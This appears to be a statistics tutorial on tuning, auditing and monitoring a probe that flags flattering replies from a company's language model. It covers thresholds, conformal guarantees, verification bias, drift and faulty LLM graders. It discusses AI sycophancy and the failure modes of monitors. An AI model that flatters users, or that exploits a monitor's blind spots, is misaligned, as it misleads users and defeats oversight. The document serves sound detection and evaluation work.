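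The company's test replies would fail that check, since none of them answers a coding question. Above a score of 0.8, the test set has 360 cases and 3 non-cases, odds of 120 to 1. Moving from a base rate of 90% to one of 1% divides the odds by 891, which gives an estimated PPV of 12%. The actual PPV in traffic is about 62%, because most non-cases there are much easier to recognise than those the engineer's prompts produced.

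### Ordinary traffic and hard negatives

The company needs replies from its own traffic, and it also needs enough of the non-cases that resemble flattery. The samples answer different questions.

| Sample | Can estimate | Cannot estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Random traffic | Firing rate, mix of replies, PPV once someone labels the alarms | TPR, since 1,000 replies hold about ten cases |
| Hard negatives | FPR on each kind of look-alike | Overall FPR or PPV, without knowing how common each kind is |
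| Replies to the engineer's prompts | TPR on flattery like that in the test | Base rate, TPR on subtler flattery |

Reviewers sort a random sample of traffic into types and find that 95% of the non-cases contain no judgement of the user's work, 4% contain deserved praise and 1% contain frank criticism. The company then collects more examples of each type and counts the false alarms at a threshold of 0.8.

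| Type of non-case | Share of non-cases in traffic | Number tested | False alarms | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judgement of the user's work | 95% | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Deserved praise | 4% | 400 | 36 | 9% |
| Frank criticism | 1% | 400 | 18 | 4.5% |

Of the 10,000 replies in the first row, reviewers need to read only those that score above the threshold, removing any that contain real flattery. Any flattery missed below the threshold makes the denominator only about 0.2% too large.

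To get the FPR in traffic, the company weights each type by its share:

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.04 × 9% + 0.01 × 4.5% = 0.5%

At a TPR of 80%, that gives a PPV of 62%. The first row alone gives a PPV of 89%, so it would have been easy to overlook the unlabelled hard negatives in everyday traffic. Pooling the other two rows without weights gives a PPV of 11%.

*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* points out that base-rate adjustments may fail when the distributions within the classes change. It proposes dividing each class into subclasses and re-estimating their shares from unlabelled data, assuming that nothing else has changed. For the company, that assumption would mean that deserved praise in the sample scores like deserved praise in traffic.

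Reweighting can't correct for a type of reply that is missing from the sample. The engineer's 500 replies include no answers to coding questions, so no weighting of them could have produced the 0.5%.

Reweighting can also show how much of a difference between two test sets comes from their mix of prompts. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) studied language models that grade whether another model went along with harmful requests. The tested model failed to refuse 58.1% of prompts based on one benchmark and 42.8% of those based on another. After she reweighted both sets to the same mix of topics, the gap fell from 15.3 points to 11.4, with an interval that included zero.

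### Choosing the new threshold

With the weighted FPRs, the company can compare thresholds on a million replies, of which it expects 10,000 to be flattering.

| Threshold | TPR | FPR | True alarms | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99% | 39% | 9,911 | 390,089 | 2.5% |
| 0.6 | 96% | 3% | 9,600 | 29,700 | 24% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 0.5% | 8,000 | 4,950 | 62% |
| 0.9 | 60% | 0.2% | 6,000 | 1,980 | 75% |

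Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 adds 1.5 false alarms for each additional case caught. Lowering it further to 0.6 adds about 15 per case. The company would accept five, so it chooses 0.8, which also has the highest net benefit of the four thresholds at that ratio. Maximising J would have led it to choose 0.6, which produces three times as many alarms.

The firing rate at 0.8 is 1.295%. Because J is now 0.795, the Rogan-Gladen estimate has become usable:

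(0.01295 − 0.005) / 0.795 = 1.0%

The FPR could be anywhere from about 0.37% to 0.63%, but this moves the estimated base rate only between 0.8% and 1.2%. A larger error could come from the TPR, which the company measured on flattery that its engineer had provoked. If the probe catches only 60% of the flattery in traffic, the base rate is 1.3%.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

The company might want a firmer promise than a TPR of 80% on one sample. Conformal risk control, developed by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) in *Conformal Risk Control*, limits an expected error rate without assuming that scores follow a bell curve or any other shape. To keep the miss rate at or below α with n labelled cases, one takes the highest threshold at which

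(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 counts the next, unseen case as a miss. The rule works because a new case from the same source is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores. At a threshold of 0.8, the probe misses 90 of its 450 cases, which gives 91 / 451, or 20.2%. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 20% therefore requires a threshold just low enough to catch one more case. The same rule limits the FPR when applied to false alarms among non-cases. With 50 non-cases, it can't guarantee an FPR below 1 / 51, or about 2%. Guaranteeing at most 0.5% requires at least 199 non-cases.

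Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on software that outlines polyps in images of the gut, with a limit of 10% on the share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The guarantee applies to the average over many calibration sets, and *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) stresses that the limit may not hold for the one set a user has. With 450 cases and a limit of 20%, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from 16% to 24%.

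*Conformal Risk Training* (2025) names two main limitations of the method. The error must never increase as the threshold becomes more cautious, which rules out a direct guarantee for the PPV, since a stricter threshold can lower it. More seriously, the calibration data and future inputs must be exchangeable, as if drawn at random from one population. The company's 20% limit would therefore cover further replies to prompts that its engineer writes, but not flattery in real traffic. If the mix of types changes in a known way, weighting the calibration data can restore the guarantee, but this requires the same information about traffic as the reweighting above.

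*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) reports that when the data changed over time, a fixed conformal threshold exceeded the error limit it was meant to guarantee in 15 of 25 setups. A version that keeps adjusting to observed errors exceeded it in only one. When the test moved to a different dataset, both exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 runs, partly because the 10% limit was impossible to meet with underlying error rates of 40% to 84%.

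*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) ran a harder test on 16 streams of questions, ordered to make each method fail. The adjusting version failed in 15 streams, and ordinary conformal risk control failed in four. The paper's own method never failed, but in nine streams both it and conformal risk control never acted. A detector that never acts can't exceed a limit on wrong actions, so failure counts have to be reported with how often each method did not act.

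### Auditing alarms and misses

After release, the probe flags 12,950 of the first million replies. Reviewers label a random 400 of them and find about 247 true alarms. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.618 × 0.382 / 400) = 4.8 percentage points

which is precise enough for most decisions. The 400 must be a random draw. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that predictive values stay unbiased when the test result alone determines who gets the definitive check, but not when other information about the patient also plays a part. If reviewers picked the alarms that looked most interesting, they would bias the PPV in the same way.

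Labelling only the alarms does not reveal the TPR, because every case the reviewers find is one that the probe caught, so the TPR appears to be 100%. Doctors call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer, where only men whose PSA is above a certain level are advised to have a biopsy. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, a review of 112 studies in major medical journals found this bias in 54% of them.

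In 1983 Begg and Greenes published a correction. One labels some of the unflagged inputs as well, and assumes that the unlabelled ones contain cases at the same rate. If m is the share of cases among the unflagged inputs, then

TPR = f × PPV / (f × PPV + (1 − f) × m)

Of the 987,050 replies that the probe did not flag, about 2,000 are flattering, so m is 0.2%. A random sample of 400 unflagged replies would contain no flattering ones 44% of the time, and the estimated TPR would then be 100%. With one flattering reply in the sample, the estimate would be 76%, and with two it would be 62%. The simulation study that describes the PSA example found such corrections inadequate when there are few false negatives, as in the company's case.

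The company can do better by sampling replies according to score. The table divides the million replies into score bands and shows the number of cases expected in each, based on the test set.

| Score | Replies | Expected cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 (flagged) | 12,950 | 8,000 | 62% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 26,350 | 1,600 | 6.1% |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 360,700 | 311 | 0.09% |
| Below 0.2 | 600,000 | 89 | 0.015% |

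Labeling a thousand replies from the band just below the threshold should find about 61 cases of missed flattery, which puts the total missed in that band at 1,600, give or take 400. Labeling the same number sampled from all the unflagged replies would find about two. The cases found in the band can also be used as real examples for retraining.

The two lowest bands still leave the TPR uncertain. Labeling a thousand examples from them would probably turn up no flattery, but by the rule of three they could contain up to 2,900 cases, so the TPR could be as low as 64%. User complaints or a second detector might uncover some of these cases. Those would show what kinds of flattery the probe misses, but not how often it misses them, because they wouldn't be a random sample either.

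To combine the bands, the company has to weight each label by the number of replies it represents, and unequal weights reduce precision. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

In Bin Safi's study, people rated stratified samples of 99 and 89 responses, which after weighting were worth only 59 and 33.

### When to abandon the detector

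Moving the threshold worked for this company because the classifier generally scored positive cases higher than negative ones. If the AUROC on fresh traffic had been close to 0.5, and the sample had included enough cases to reveal a useful signal, no threshold would have helped.

A detector can also be informative but too weak for its job. If the company's reviewers need at least one alarm in five to be true and the base rate is 1%, the formula used for intrusion detection gives a minimum likelihood ratio of 25. The probe's ratio at a threshold of 0.8 is 160, which is enough. A probe that reached 25 only at thresholds where it caught almost nothing would be useless to the reviewers on its own, though it could still serve as the first stage of a cascade.

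The hard negatives also test whether the probe can distinguish flattery from deserved praise. If it fired equally often on both, it would be a detector of praise in general. Its AUROC on all traffic could still be high, since most replies contain no praise. In that case, the company should retrain the probe with the 800 hard negatives it has already collected.

Sometimes the problem is the definition of the property. If reviewers can't agree on which replies are flattering, the company can't measure TPR or FPR reliably. In one set from Bin Safi's study, two people agreed on 85% of the responses they both rated. But human raters agreed with her reference grader, a language model, on less than half of the responses it had labeled evasive. A company whose labels show this much disagreement should settle its definition before it judges the probe.

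### Monitoring after release

On a day with 100,000 replies, the company expects about 1,295 alarms. Chance alone should rarely move that by more than 70, so a larger change probably has another cause. Suppose the firing rate rises from 1.3% to 1.8%. If flattery has become more common, the base rate is now about 1.7% and the PPV has risen to 73%. If instead the company has added a feature for reviewing essays, and deserved praise has grown from 4% to 10% of non-cases, the FPR is now about 1% and the PPV has fallen to 44%. Labelling a hundred randomly chosen alarms is enough to distinguish these two explanations.

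Lipton and colleagues give a similar example, in which a program that normally finds pneumonia in 0.1% of X-rays suddenly finds it in 5%. They recommend a statistical test that compares the classifier's recent outputs with its earlier ones. Comparing all the scores is better than comparing only the firing rate, which would stay the same if a rise in false alarms offset a fall in true ones, though identical score distributions don't prove that nothing has changed.

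Some shifts make it obvious, even without the true labels, that a threshold no longer fits. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) tested a conformal method that returns a set of plausible labels for each input. The set should rarely be empty, but it was empty 96% to 100% of the time when the inputs came from a different dataset. For smaller shifts, *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) suggests measuring how far the data have moved and recalibrating as the shift nears the point where the old threshold exceeds its error limit.

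If the company uses a language model to label its alarms, it has to monitor that model too. Bin Safi had eight models sort 900 responses to harmful requests into refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. Llama-3.1-8B labelled none of them as compliance, although the reference grader found 128. It labelled 96 of these as evasion and the other 32 as refusals. It still agreed with the reference on 78.0% of all responses, because most were refusals. Labelling every response a refusal would have produced almost 72% agreement.

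Counting how often each grader uses each label reveals this fault without human labels. Bin Safi's rule flags a grader that uses a label at most a third as often as another grader, provided the other uses it for at least 10% of responses. A later version compares each grader with the one that uses the label second most often, and it allows comparisons only with graders that agree with the reference more often than giving the same answer every time would. This prevents one grader that overuses a label from making the others look faulty.

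The 10% condition prevents the rule from checking for flattery in random traffic, where flattery makes up 1% of replies. The rule does work on the alarms, about 62% of which should be flattery. If the company's grader began to label most undeserved praise as deserved, the PPV would seem to fall sharply even though the probe had not changed. Comparing the grader's counts with a second grader's on the same alarms would reveal the mistake before anyone moved the threshold.
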